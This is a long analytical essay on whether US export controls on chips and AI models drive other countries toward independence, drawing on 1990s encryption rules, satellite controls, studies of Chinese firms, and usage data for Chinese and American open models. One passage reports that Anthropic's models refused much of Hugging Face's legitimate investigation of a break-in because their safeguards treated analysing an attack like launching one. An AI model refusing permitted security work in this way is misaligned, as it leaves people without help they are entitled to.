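Designing a chip costs about the same whether the maker sells a thousand or a million. For example, if the design costs $500 million and each chip sells for $5,000 more than it costs to manufacture, the maker breaks even at 100,000 chips. If local customers prefer Nvidia and would buy only 40,000, the maker has no reason to design the chip. If an export control raises its orders to 150,000, designing it becomes profitable. Liu and colleagues cite a historical parallel from the economist Réka Juhász, who found that the blockade of France during the Napoleonic Wars led French producers to adopt mechanized cotton spinning, with lasting effects on French industry.

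This works only if customers have no other suppliers. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that if American chip companies lost the entire Chinese market at once, they would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year, but mainland Chinese firms would gain only about $9 billion of that. South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms would each gain more. Long's employer, a Washington think tank, opposes broad chip controls, and the estimate comes from a model of a hypothetical event. Still, the result conflicts with a popular argument against controls, that they mainly hand the market to Chinese chipmakers.

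Domestic suppliers also need to believe the control will last. After Washington's reversals on the H20 and the H200, a Chinese chipmaker planning a new factory has to allow for another reversal. Beijing has dealt with this by itself restricting demand for American chips. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, it discouraged Chinese labs from buying the H200, although the chip outperforms the domestic ones they can get. Beijing therefore created some of the protected market for Huawei's chips, and that part might exist in some form without American controls.

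For AI models, the other foreign supplier is usually a Chinese developer that gives its weights away. If Washington cut Indonesia off from American models, most Indonesian customers would presumably switch to Qwen or Kimi rather than to an Indonesian start-up. The market-size argument is therefore stronger for Chinese chipmakers than for new model developers in third countries.

### Encryption in the 1990s

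For most of the 1990s, American companies could generally export encryption software only if it used short keys, at first 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 128-bit key is 2^88 times as hard to guess as a 40-bit one. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the aim as delaying the spread of strong encryption. Senior intelligence officials accepted that it would eventually spread, so the existence of foreign encryption products doesn't by itself prove that the policy failed.

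*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption. Some of the makers advertised that American rules did not apply to them. Cybernetica, in Estonia, told customers that its software had no "political" limits on key length, and Data Fellows, in Finland, compared its products favorably with weakened American ones.

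The clearest example of the market-size effect in Hoffman and colleagues' report is Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. It entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998, according to a US government advisory committee quoted in the report, Brokat had half of the European market for internet banking software, and encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. The export control had given it a way into a business much larger than encryption. India considered a purchasing rule that was closer to insurance. After its defense research agency warned that exportable American products were too weak to rely on, another agency said it might require Indian financial institutions to buy Indian security software.

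The count is weak evidence that American controls caused the growth in foreign encryption products. The internet was growing quickly everywhere, and companies would have written more encryption software with or without the controls. Hoffman and colleagues did not update the count of American products, which stood at 963 in 1997, so their figures don't show whether foreign products were catching up. Some of the growth may only reflect a better search. Mexico's count rose from one to six because the researchers found five products from a single company that had existed since 1996. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that opposed the controls, paid for part of the work.

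Free software offers better evidence because its history sometimes shows why a programmer wrote it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed Kerberos, a system for logging in securely over a network, and released a version abroad without the encryption to comply with export rules. Eric Young, an Australian programmer, wrote his own encryption code to replace what MIT had removed. He and a colleague, Tim Hudson, later wrote SSLeay, a free library for secure web connections. Netscape published its browser's source code without the encryption in March 1998, and within about a day a group that included Young and Hudson released a version with encryption restored.

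U.S. export rules made it hard for American programmers to contribute to open-source encryption projects, as Hecker (2000) explained in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*. Some projects went on without American programmers, refusing their contributions because accepting them could have brought the whole program under U.S. export controls.

The government simplified the rules in January 2000, as its *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) records, but the foreign projects continued. OpenSSL, the successor to SSLeay, became the standard encryption library for much of the web. GnuPG, a German program for encrypting email, received money from the German government and is still in use. In 2000 the United States chose a Belgian design, Rijndael, as its new encryption standard from 15 candidates, ten of which came from abroad.

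All three incentives worked here because the United States controlled nothing an author needed. The mathematics was in textbooks and journals, and an ordinary computer was enough to write and test the code. Adapting an existing open-weight model is nearly as easy today. Training a frontier model is much harder because it requires the chips that the controls restrict.

### Satellites after 1999

Satellites are closer to chips in that their makers need expensive parts from many suppliers. Congress moved commercial satellites onto the list of controlled weapons in 1999, after an investigation into technical help that American companies had given China following failed rocket launches. Exporting a satellite, or many of its parts, then required State Department permission under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), even if the buyer was a European ally.

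European manufacturers already built good satellites, so customers who disliked the delays could buy from them. The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, offered an "ITAR-free" satellite with no controlled American parts, which a Chinese rocket could launch without American permission. A Chinese rocket launched ChinaSat 6B on that basis in 2007. But avoiding controlled parts was harder than it seemed. In 2013 the American component maker Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle charges that included exporting controlled parts without permission. Thales said it had relied on its suppliers' assurances about what the rules covered.

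American manufacturers' share of the commercial satellite market fell after 1999, and the industry blamed the export rules. How much of the fall the rules caused is disputed. The telecommunications crash cut demand for satellites from about 2001, and European makers had been improving for years. Many companies reported losing sales to the rules when the Commerce Department surveyed them in 2007, but a company that loses a contract has reason to blame regulation before its own price or design. The market was also small enough for chance to matter. If customers order 20 large satellites in a year, each order is worth five percentage points of market share.

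A January 2013 law let the president move commercial satellites off the weapons list, and the new rules followed in 2014. The case supports a limited form of the insurance and market-size arguments, since customers paid to avoid depending on American permission and the sales went to established European companies. It gives little reason to expect the newcomers that the third projection requires.

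### Chinese companies under American controls

Studies of Chinese companies are better than either of these histories at separating cause from coincidence. The strongest evidence that controls spur innovation comes from a US rule of June 2007 that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. Officials had proposed to control 77 categories but dropped 18 after a review. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported the 59 controlled categories with firms that had imported only the 18 dropped ones, before and after the rule.

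The firms that lost access imported 89.5 percent less of the controlled goods by value from the United States and 55.4 percent less from the whole world, so other foreign sellers only partly filled the gap. They increased research spending by 49.1 percent and patent applications by 41.3 percent compared with the other group. They also applied for more patents in unrelated fields, which suggests that they redesigned products instead of only copying the missing parts. Despite this added innovation, their sales fell 3.4 percent.

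As the market-size argument predicts, Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in those technologies. But the numbers were small, rising from about one application a year for every 50 firms to one for every 11. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a closely similar one, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

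*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found the opposite effect for a different control, the Entity List. The list names foreign companies and institutions that American exporters may supply only with permission, which officials usually refuse. Cao and colleagues compared listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted firms in the same industries. Being on the list reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9 percent, or by 14.0 percent after adjusting for patent quality, measured by citations from later patents.

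The two results can be reconciled. The 2007 rule restricted particular products but left a firm's other ties alone, while the Entity List can also interrupt a company's exchange of knowledge with Americans. Cao and colleagues found that the whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, and that listed firms without such partners applied for more patents. The firms with American partners had lost access to knowledge they needed to build substitutes. Cao and colleagues also found that companies in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned firms produced slightly more patents, so both studies show a gain among suppliers.

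Smaller studies of the Entity List are just as divided. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) matched listed and unlisted firms using data from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in research spending. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which covers companies on the Chinese stock market from 2017 to 2022, found more patents and research, mainly at firms facing strong competition and high input costs, as Hicks's argument predicts.

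*U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that a firm's research intensity rose 16.58 percent in the year after listing. Research intensity is usually research spending divided by sales, so it also rises when sales fall. If research spending stayed the same, a drop in sales of about 14 percent would produce this increase. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found that listing causes significant declines in revenue, employment and assets. The study attributes the rise in intensity to greater investment, but a figure for research spending alone would be more convincing evidence.

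*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a New York Fed study, tracked Chinese companies' supply relationships for three years before and after each company's first listing, and compared these companies with others that had not been listed. The listed companies ended more relationships with American suppliers and formed new ones with Chinese suppliers, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Their existing non-American suppliers had higher revenue afterwards, especially those based in countries allied with the United States. Large Chinese firms bought chipmaking machines from ASML, in the Netherlands, for years before the Dutch government restricted those sales too.

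American suppliers also cut back on Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared the goods would be passed on. They ended these relationships 50 to 75 percent more often than comparable firms did, which gave Chinese suppliers potential customers beyond those the rules covered. The affected American companies lost about $130 billion in combined market value. Investors expected Chinese suppliers to benefit, since those suppliers' shares rose 3.48 percent more than the market would predict when Washington listed a customer, according to *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*. That study attributes most of the later innovation to state-owned firms, whereas Liu and colleagues found that private firms had led after 2007. Government money may explain some of the difference.

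A count of suppliers does not show whether the new suppliers' products are as good. None of these studies isolates the effect of the October 2022 chip rules, which cover a whole country and a product that has been hard to replace. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* is generally critical of export controls but accepts that those on chipmaking equipment still impose real costs and delays.

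### Did chip limits make Chinese models efficient?

Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest that denying China chips may have forced it to build cheaper models and give them away. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, considers China's open-weight strategy partly "an unintended byproduct of US export controls". Efficiency and openness are separate claims, since a company can build models cheaply without releasing them.

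The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, makes a different argument in its paper *Two Loops*. According to the news report *China’s use of open‑source AI threatens the US lead in AI development* (2026), the commission thinks that open models reduce the compute needed to use AI in factories, that the factories then generate data that improves the models, and that chip controls do little to stop this. This argument is about the limits of the controls and does not claim that they caused the models' efficiency.

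DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, provides the best evidence that restricted buyers did build their own technology. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, Nvidia's export version of the H100, which exchanges data with neighboring chips at less than half the H100's speed. DeepSeek's engineers wrote unusually low-level code to manage communication between chips and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for it. A developer with unrestricted H100s would have had little reason to do this, so the export control very probably caused it.

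But that work explains little of V3's low cost. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training V3 took about 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, because its mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Llama 3.1, which Meta released five months earlier, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 11.5 times as much. It uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 10.9 times as many as V3, so the mixture-of-experts design accounts for nearly all of the difference in training operations. Google researchers applied that design to language models in 2017, and the French company Mistral, which faced no chip controls, published a well-known open model of this kind a year before V3.

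The compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance was also falling everywhere. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had halved about every eight months since 2012. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 was roughly in line with this trend. He supports chip controls and competes with DeepSeek, but the trend predates the controls by a decade, so a Chinese company that only kept up with it would have looked much more efficient in 2024 than in 2022.

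Chinese developers had more good chips than accounts of scarcity suggest. Before the controls began, High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, reportedly bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. Nvidia could also sell the H800 to China for a year after the controls began. If the White House is right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand, K3 shows what a company can do by getting around the controls, but is weak evidence of what it can do without the chips.

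The developers themselves describe the controls as an obstacle. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on V3.2 attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to having used less training compute than the leading closed models, and said the company planned to use more. A company asking for chips has some reason to exaggerate, though admitting a weakness in its own product could hurt its reputation.

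Efficiency methods also help developers who have plenty of chips. If one developer has 10,000 chips and another has 100,000, a published method that doubles what each chip can do gives them the equivalent of 20,000 and 200,000. The larger developer still has ten times as much computing power, and the gap has grown from the equivalent of 90,000 chips to 180,000. A method narrows the ratio only if it fixes a handicap the larger developer doesn't have, as DeepSeek's work on slow connections between chips did.

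The commission's argument about factories still holds despite this objection. Once a model is good enough to spot a faulty weld, more compute adds little, so a cheaper method mainly helps companies that couldn't afford the task before. The commission cites an Nvidia paper which found that small models can do most of the routine steps in automated work at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of the largest ones. Chip limits may therefore slow the use of AI in Chinese industry much less than they slow the training of frontier models.

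The controls probably changed what Chinese engineers worked on and led them to use compute somewhat more efficiently, but there is little evidence that they made Chinese models better than free access to chips would have. Showing that they did would require finding methods that Chinese developers invented because of the limits and that saved more compute than the limits took away. DeepSeek's traffic management recovered part of the speed that the rules had removed, and could hardly do more than that.

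### Why Chinese developers publish

Some Chinese developers were interested in open, efficient models before chip controls created a shortage, which weakens the case that the controls caused openness. Researchers at Tsinghua University and Zhipu (now Z.ai) released GLM-130B in August 2022, two months before the first chip rules. They gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, and had compressed the model enough to run on four gaming graphics cards.

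The shortage also did not lead every Chinese company to publish its models. Baidu, the search company, had faced the same chip rules as its rivals since 2022, and its founder, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that closed models were better. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's R1 had won users around the world, Baidu announced that it would open its next main model. The chip rules had changed little in the meantime, but companies selling access to closed models now had a free domestic rival that was about as good.

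The controls could still have contributed indirectly to this openness if they helped make DeepSeek's models cheap and cheap open models forced Baidu and others to publish. Webster's point that scarce chips encourage companies to publish also supports this. But most of V3's saving in training compute came from a design that was public before the rules existed, and DeepSeek had published its models since 2023, which it described as a matter of principle. Without the chip rules, Baidu would probably have faced a similar competitor, perhaps one with larger models.

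## Who builds open models independently, and whether controls caused it

At least four developers released frontier open-weight models in 2026, by the twelve-month cutoff. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are Chinese, and Amazon is American. The third projection is that this number will be higher in 2028, and that more of these developers will manage without US-designed chips. Governments in Europe, Asia and the Gulf have also paid for open models, often citing AI sovereignty, the ability to use AI without another government's permission. According to the National Law Review, France's Mistral is the only company outside the US and China that comes close to the frontier, and its current flagship falls short.

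There may be no developer that has trained a frontier open model without American chips. In February 2026, news reports said Z.ai had trained GLM-5 on Huawei chips, but Z.ai's own notes describe running the model on Chinese chips, which is much easier than training it on them. Huawei trained an open-weight model, Pangu Pro MoE, on about 4,000 of its Ascend processors and published it in June 2025. At 72 billion parameters, it was a useful mid-sized model but well short of the frontier.

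### Degrees of independence

Developers outside the United States and China get their weights in one of three ways, and each leaves them exposed to a different kind of cutoff:

- **Adapted from a foreign open model.** The developer downloads weights, usually Chinese or American, and trains them a little further on its own data. A few engineers can do this in weeks. If the original developer stops publishing, the adapted model keeps working but has no successor.
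- **Trained from scratch on rented or foreign-owned chips.** The developer has its own weights. The owner of the chips, or that owner's government, can stop it from training the next version.
- **Trained from scratch on domestically controlled compute.** A company or public body in the country owns the machine, so no foreign landlord can end the work. Outside China the chips are nearly always Nvidia's, so the country still depends on American permission to replace them.

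Switzerland's Apertus is the best-documented model trained on domestically controlled compute. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing center released it in September 2025. They trained the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). They used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia chips in Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. The run took about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of what the largest known Chinese runs used.

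The main Apertus training run used about 6 million chip-hours, worth about $15 million at $2.50 an hour, compared with about $35 million for the largest known Chinese run. The gap in capability is much larger than the gap in cost. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Ibrahim (2026) cites an estimate by the Swiss company Artificialy that the first Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at release. Some of that gap came from the team's decisions to leave out web pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling and to use languages other than English for about 40 percent of the text. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models".

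The Swiss team still depended on American suppliers even though it owned the machine. It built its training code on Nvidia's software, and a fault in Nvidia's driver made the machine's speed unpredictable until engineers switched off the feature responsible. Hernández-Cano and colleagues thought only a driver update could fully solve a separate memory problem. A supplier that withheld such updates could slow development of the next Apertus model without taking back any chips.

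Mistral also trains from scratch. It used 3,000 Nvidia H200s to train Mistral Large 3, which it released under the Apache 2.0 license in December 2025. The Indian start-up Sarvam adapted a Mistral model in May 2025, then trained its own 30-billion- and 105-billion-parameter models on Nvidia chips that the Indian government subsidized. South Korea chose five teams for a national program in August 2025 and made independence a condition. According to the National Law Review, the country reportedly cut Naver, its largest internet company, from the program for using other developers' pre-trained components.

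The United Arab Emirates and Singapore have moved in opposite directions. K2 Think's makers in the UAE built the first version on Alibaba's Qwen, but the second, released in January 2026, uses a base model they trained themselves. Singapore's SEA-LION project trained small models from scratch in 2023 and has since adapted models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Its leader, Leslie Teo, told Ibrahim that the project also adapted Apertus because researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model.

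Graylin and Rosenwasser describe Rio de Janeiro's model as another adaptation of Qwen. They also mention Fugu Ultra, which the Tokyo company Sakana advertises as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Sakana is best known for combining existing models, and Fugu apparently does the same by dividing a task among several companies' models. This protects customers who lose access to one model, because they still have the others, but Sakana depends on other developers continuing to supply models.

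| Project | Position on the scale | Base | What a foreign government could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland) | From scratch, domestic compute | Its own | New Nvidia chips and driver updates |
| Korean national program | From scratch, chips in Korea | Its own, as a condition of funding | New Nvidia chips |
| Sarvam (India) | From scratch, chips in India | Its own since 2026 | New Nvidia chips |
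| Mistral Large 3 (France) | From scratch, probably on rented chips | Its own | Nvidia chips |
| K2 Think (UAE) | Adapted, then from scratch since January 2026 | Qwen, then its own | New American chips |
| SEA-LION (Singapore) | Adapted | Mainly Qwen; also Google's, Meta's and Swiss models | New open releases |
| Rio de Janeiro's model | Adapted | Qwen | New open releases |
| Fugu Ultra (Japan) | Apparently a coordinator of other models | Several companies' models | Access to those models |

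### What a project loses when its base disappears

If foreign developers stopped sharing models, three of the eight projects would lose the base for their next version, and until January K2 Think would have been a fourth. Ordinary developers depend on foreign models even more. Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* reports on a study by the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea, which covered 1,845 models that South Korean accounts posted between January and August 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for open weights. Developers built 49.3 percent of them on Chinese models, 35.9 percent on American ones and 14.9 percent on Korean ones. About 85 percent therefore had a foreign base, although the South Korean government has put around 200 billion won ($151 million) into a program for homegrown models.

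In 2023, only 1.2 percent of Korean releases were built on Chinese models, and 79.5 percent on American ones. That leaves at most 19.3 percent for Korean models, so their share has probably fallen a little since. Korean developers mostly replaced one foreign base with another. The study counts uploads, however, so a student's weekend experiment counts as much as a national model that took months to train.

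Losing access to new open models is less urgent than it sounds, because a model that a team has already adapted keeps working. Epoch AI put the best open weights about four months behind the closed frontier in early 2026. If a team took two months to adapt them, its model would be six months behind. If all open releases stopped that day, the model would fall one more month behind each month, and it would take a year and a half to be as far behind as the first Apertus was at launch. A government that only wants the most capable model it can run should therefore adapt an open one, and would have time to change course if releases ended.

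The argument for training from scratch rests on benefits that last beyond that year and a half. A country that has trained models has engineers who know how to train the next one. It also knows what data its model was trained on. This matters to users such as the migration office of the Swiss canton of Ticino, which uses Apertus to translate personal documents. These benefits don't depend on export controls.

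### Whether controls explain who trains from scratch

If fear of American controls drove countries to train their own models, the countries that the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped should have done so more than the exempt allies. But South Korea, an exempt ally, set the strictest independence requirement, while Singapore, which would have been capped, moved toward adapting foreign models.

The Diffusion Rule would also have capped chip exports to India and Switzerland, and both countries have models trained from scratch. But India approved its national AI program in March 2024, and Switzerland announced the Alps supercomputer in 2021, before the first American chip rules. *Compliant by design*, an article from the Swiss academy of engineering (SATW), calls it fortunate that Switzerland bought its chips before Washington restricted them. If that refers to the Diffusion Rule, the restriction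 never took effect.

India's case shows how hard it is to separate the effect of export controls from other causes. On January 30, 2025, its government invited companies to propose a national model. This was 17 days after the Diffusion Rule but only ten days after DeepSeek released R1, which made a strong model look affordable to governments that had thought it out of reach.

The Emirates are the most likely case of export controls changing a project, though not in the way the projection assumes. They have needed American export licenses for advanced chips since 2023. Replacing Qwen with a homegrown base model did not reduce that dependence, because the new model still needed American chips. But it removed a Chinese component while Washington was pressing G42, the Emirati company behind K2 Think, to cut its Chinese ties. The makers may simply have wanted a better or more transparent model,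 but if the chip controls played a part, they encouraged independence from China.

### The American response

American companies can buy any chip, so they aren't publishing open models to get around export controls. But some of their customers worry about losing access to Chinese models. Amazon released Ergo, an open model, on December 1, 2026. Peter DeSantis, the executive in charge, said customers feared that new American rules could block Chinese models or make companies disclose that they use them, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended in November that the government restrict new uses of Chinese open models in critical infrastructure and other sensitive systems unless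 independent evaluators had approved the safeguards.

This is fairly good evidence that the threat of a rule helped create a market for an independent model. But the threatened rule would limit what Americans may use, so it differs from an export control, which limits what foreigners may receive. Amazon also had ordinary business reasons, since it sells computing power and its own Trainium chips, and Ergo runs on both. In Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026), Ron Diamant, a vice president in Amazon's chip division, said that no American company of Amazon's standing was offering an open-weight model and that Amazon had "decided to plug that hole".

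Ergo counts toward the third projection, which requires only public weights, but may not count toward the projection on permissive licenses. ABC Money reports that Ergo's license restricts resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue. A Ugandan hospital could run Ergo freely, but a large hosting company might need Amazon's agreement to sell access to it. Such a requirement would weaken the competition among hosts that makes large open models affordable.

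Nvidia was publishing large open models before the June 2026 order. It released Nemotron 3 Ultra a week earlier, on June 5, according to the marketing agency blog Digital Applied (2026). Nvidia included the base version, from before the final training, so that other developers could adapt it. PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* reports that Nvidia had another open family ready in the week Ergo came out. In The Daily Upside's *Nvidia makes its latest show of support for open source AI*, Info-Tech Research Group analyst Bill Wong said Nvidia releases open models because customers who pay nothing for the model have more money for hardware. Nvidia would have this motive even without export controls.

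Like Singapore and Rio, some American start-ups build on foreign models. Thorbecke reported in *How much of Silicon Valley's AI boom is powered by China's models?* (late 2025) that Cognition, a coding company valued at around $10 billion, seemed to have built its new agent on a Z.ai model. Thinking Machines Lab, which has since released open models of its own, said that some of its research built on work by Alibaba's Qwen team.

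Washington has mostly debated whether to restrict Chinese open models or promote American ones. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted a letter signed by two dozen companies and groups, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. It asked lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", as quoted in *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On September 1 Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote American open models and require regular public warnings about the risks of models from adversary countries. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes the bill similarly. Neither account mentions money or chips for training, so the bill as they describe it would affect demand for open models more than supply.

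The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that developers cannot plan around American open models because companies publish them irregularly. It proposes that AI companies that want antitrust protection to cooperate on security should have to publish capable open models on a fixed schedule, after independent safety tests. This would address a real weakness of American releases, though the most advanced companies might prefer to forgo the protection and keep their weights unpublished.

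Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives a reason for wanting open weights that is unrelated to governments. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its systems in July, Anthropic's models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face finished the investigation with Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Brookings also notes that investors have put far less money into open-weight companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic, which helps explain why so few American developers compete with Chinese ones.

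### What the usage figures measure

If controls were leading buyers to seek independence, their choice of models should show it. The most quoted figures come from OpenRouter. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* cites a tracker called Five Badgers, which put Chinese models at 75 percent of OpenRouter's tokens and American models at 17 percent over two weeks in late November 2026. In the latest week as of December 3, the shares were 73 and 19 percent. Other measures favor American models.

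| Measure | Period | Chinese | American | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter tokens | Latest week as of December 3, 2026 | 73% | 19% | Companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and anyone running weights on their own machines |
| OpenRouter requests | October 5–11, 2026 | 48% | 40.3% (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) | The same users, and how much text each request involves |
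| Visits to chatbot websites | August 2025 | Most of the rest | About 93% | Apps, software built on the models, and everything since |
| AI app downloads | Third quarter of 2026 | Not given | 81% | Whether people keep using the app |
| Android AI app downloads | Up to April 2026 | 205 million | 1.35 billion | iPhones, and use on computers |

The request figures come from The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026), and the website visit figure comes from RAND's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*. The Lowy Institute's estimate that American models had more than 90 percent of traffic to American and Chinese AI websites that month is probably based on the same figure. UA.News reports that estimate along with Lowy's figure of 81 percent for app downloads. The Android totals come from the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation,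 which counted only 1.26 million downloads of Mistral's app, under a thousandth of the American total.

The OpenRouter and app figures cover different users. OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who can switch models by changing a line of code, so they respond quickly to price. Chatbot users choose a familiar name and tend to stay with it.

Tokens also say little about money. DeepSeek charges as little as 15 cents per million input tokens, according to the Dong-A Ilbo, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2. If every Chinese token cost 15 cents and every American one $2, the early December shares would give:

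Chinese: 0.73 × $0.15 = $0.11
American: 0.19 × $2.00 = $0.38

At these simplified prices, American models would account for about 78 percent of spending on the two groups while processing about a fifth of the text.

Download counts don't measure how many people use a model, because automated systems often download the same weights every time a server starts. Apertus had more than four million downloads in its first year, but its community manager knew of only about 70 outside projects using it. Published totals also vary. The National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed one billion downloads by mid-2026, while Alibaba claimed three billion in August, according to Global Times. The two totals probably cover different websites.

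Counts of derivatives, the models that other developers make by adapting a base model, are more useful because each one takes some work. Qwen is the base for roughly 40 percent of new derivatives on Hugging Face. This share is the best single measure of how much it would disrupt other developers if Alibaba stopped releasing open models, though many derivatives have no users.

Together, the figures suggest that programmers who want to avoid depending on American companies, or just want lower prices, usually switch to a Chinese model. Valentin Weber, who co-wrote a Naumann Foundation study summarized in Moneycab's *Chinas KIs überrollen Deutschland und Europa*, warns that this makes European companies dependent on decisions in Beijing.

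### The 18 days in June 2026

The shutdown of Fable 5 from June 12 to July 1 does not work as a natural experiment, an event that changes one group's circumstances for reasons unrelated to what researchers want to measure. Americans lost access too, so there is no comparison group, and too much else changed at the same time.

Chinese models were already gaining share on OpenRouter. They averaged about 13 percent of tokens in 2025 and peaked near 30 percent, according to *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (Shah, 2025). *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* (Lv, 2026) reported that by March 23, 2026 they had been ahead of American models for three straight weeks. They evidently lost the lead briefly in April. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Global Times) counts October 5–11 as the 24th consecutive week of a new lead,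 which therefore began on April 27, more than six weeks before the order.

Total paid tokens on OpenRouter also rose 44-fold between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, according to UA.News, or nearly 9 percent a week on average. At that rate, traffic would grow by about a quarter in 18 days even without an order, so a Chinese developer whose traffic rose 20 percent in June could have been losing share.

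Weekly comparisons between the two countries are noisy too:

| Week in 2026 | Chinese models (trillion tokens) | American models (trillion tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week in June | about 18 | about 5.5 | 3.3 |
| July 27 – August 2 | 28.1 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| August 3–9 | 34.3 | 9.2 | 3.7 |
| September 21–27 | 62.2 | 14.2 | 4.4 |
| October 5–11 | 86.7 | 19.0 | 4.6 |

Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) gives the August figures, along with growth rates from which the previous week's figures can be calculated. *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung* (陈, 2026) gives the September figures. The ratio fell from 6.4 to 3.7 in one week, a month after Fable 5 came back. Any effect of the order would have to be larger than that drop to stand out.

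Part of the noise probably comes from the count, which seems to include only the most popular models, so a model that enters the ranking adds all its traffic at once. In the October week, the Chinese and American totals together made up only about 61 percent of all tokens on the platform, and the five leading Chinese models accounted for nearly the whole Chinese total. In late September, the count also left out Space Bunny Alpha, an anonymous developer's model that had processed almost as many tokens as all the counted American models together. Outside testers suspected that it came from MiniMax.

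Comparing regions is more informative than comparing weeks. If fear of American cutoffs drove users to Chinese models, European companies should have switched more than American ones. Moneycab reports that Chinese models handled 58 percent of the European Union's tokens on OpenRouter in July and August, up from about 15 percent a year earlier. The share for American companies in July was also 58 percent. The two figures may be based on slightly different definitions of users, but they suggest that low prices attracted both groups. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) also reported in July that companies had been moving to cheaper Chinese models before Kimi K3 came out.

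The order had a clearer effect on what people said. According to the National Law Review, President Macron warned at the G7 summit that the ability to "turn off the switch" would hurt American AI companies as well as economies that build on American AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Palantir, an American defense contractor, urged its customers to use open-weight models to stay in control. Sakana, like Z.ai, used the shutdown in its advertising. The order probably had less influence on Rio's model, which was released two days later, since collecting data and testing even a light adaptation takes longer than that.

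The funding came even earlier. EPFL's *Apertus*, published at the model's launch in September 2025, reports that the Swiss supercomputing center had already committed over 10 million chip-hours to Apertus and related models. The team released Apertus 1.5 three weeks after Fable 5 returned, but the Zurich agency Liip was already expecting that version about two months earlier, according to its *Apertus after 8 months*. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* traces Current AI, a partnership seeking $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to commercial AI, to a Paris summit in 2025. South Korea chose its teams in August 2025, and Mistral raised €1.7 billion that September. The order may have made such projects easier to defend in budget debates, but any effect would appear only in their next budgets.

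### Evidence that would show an effect

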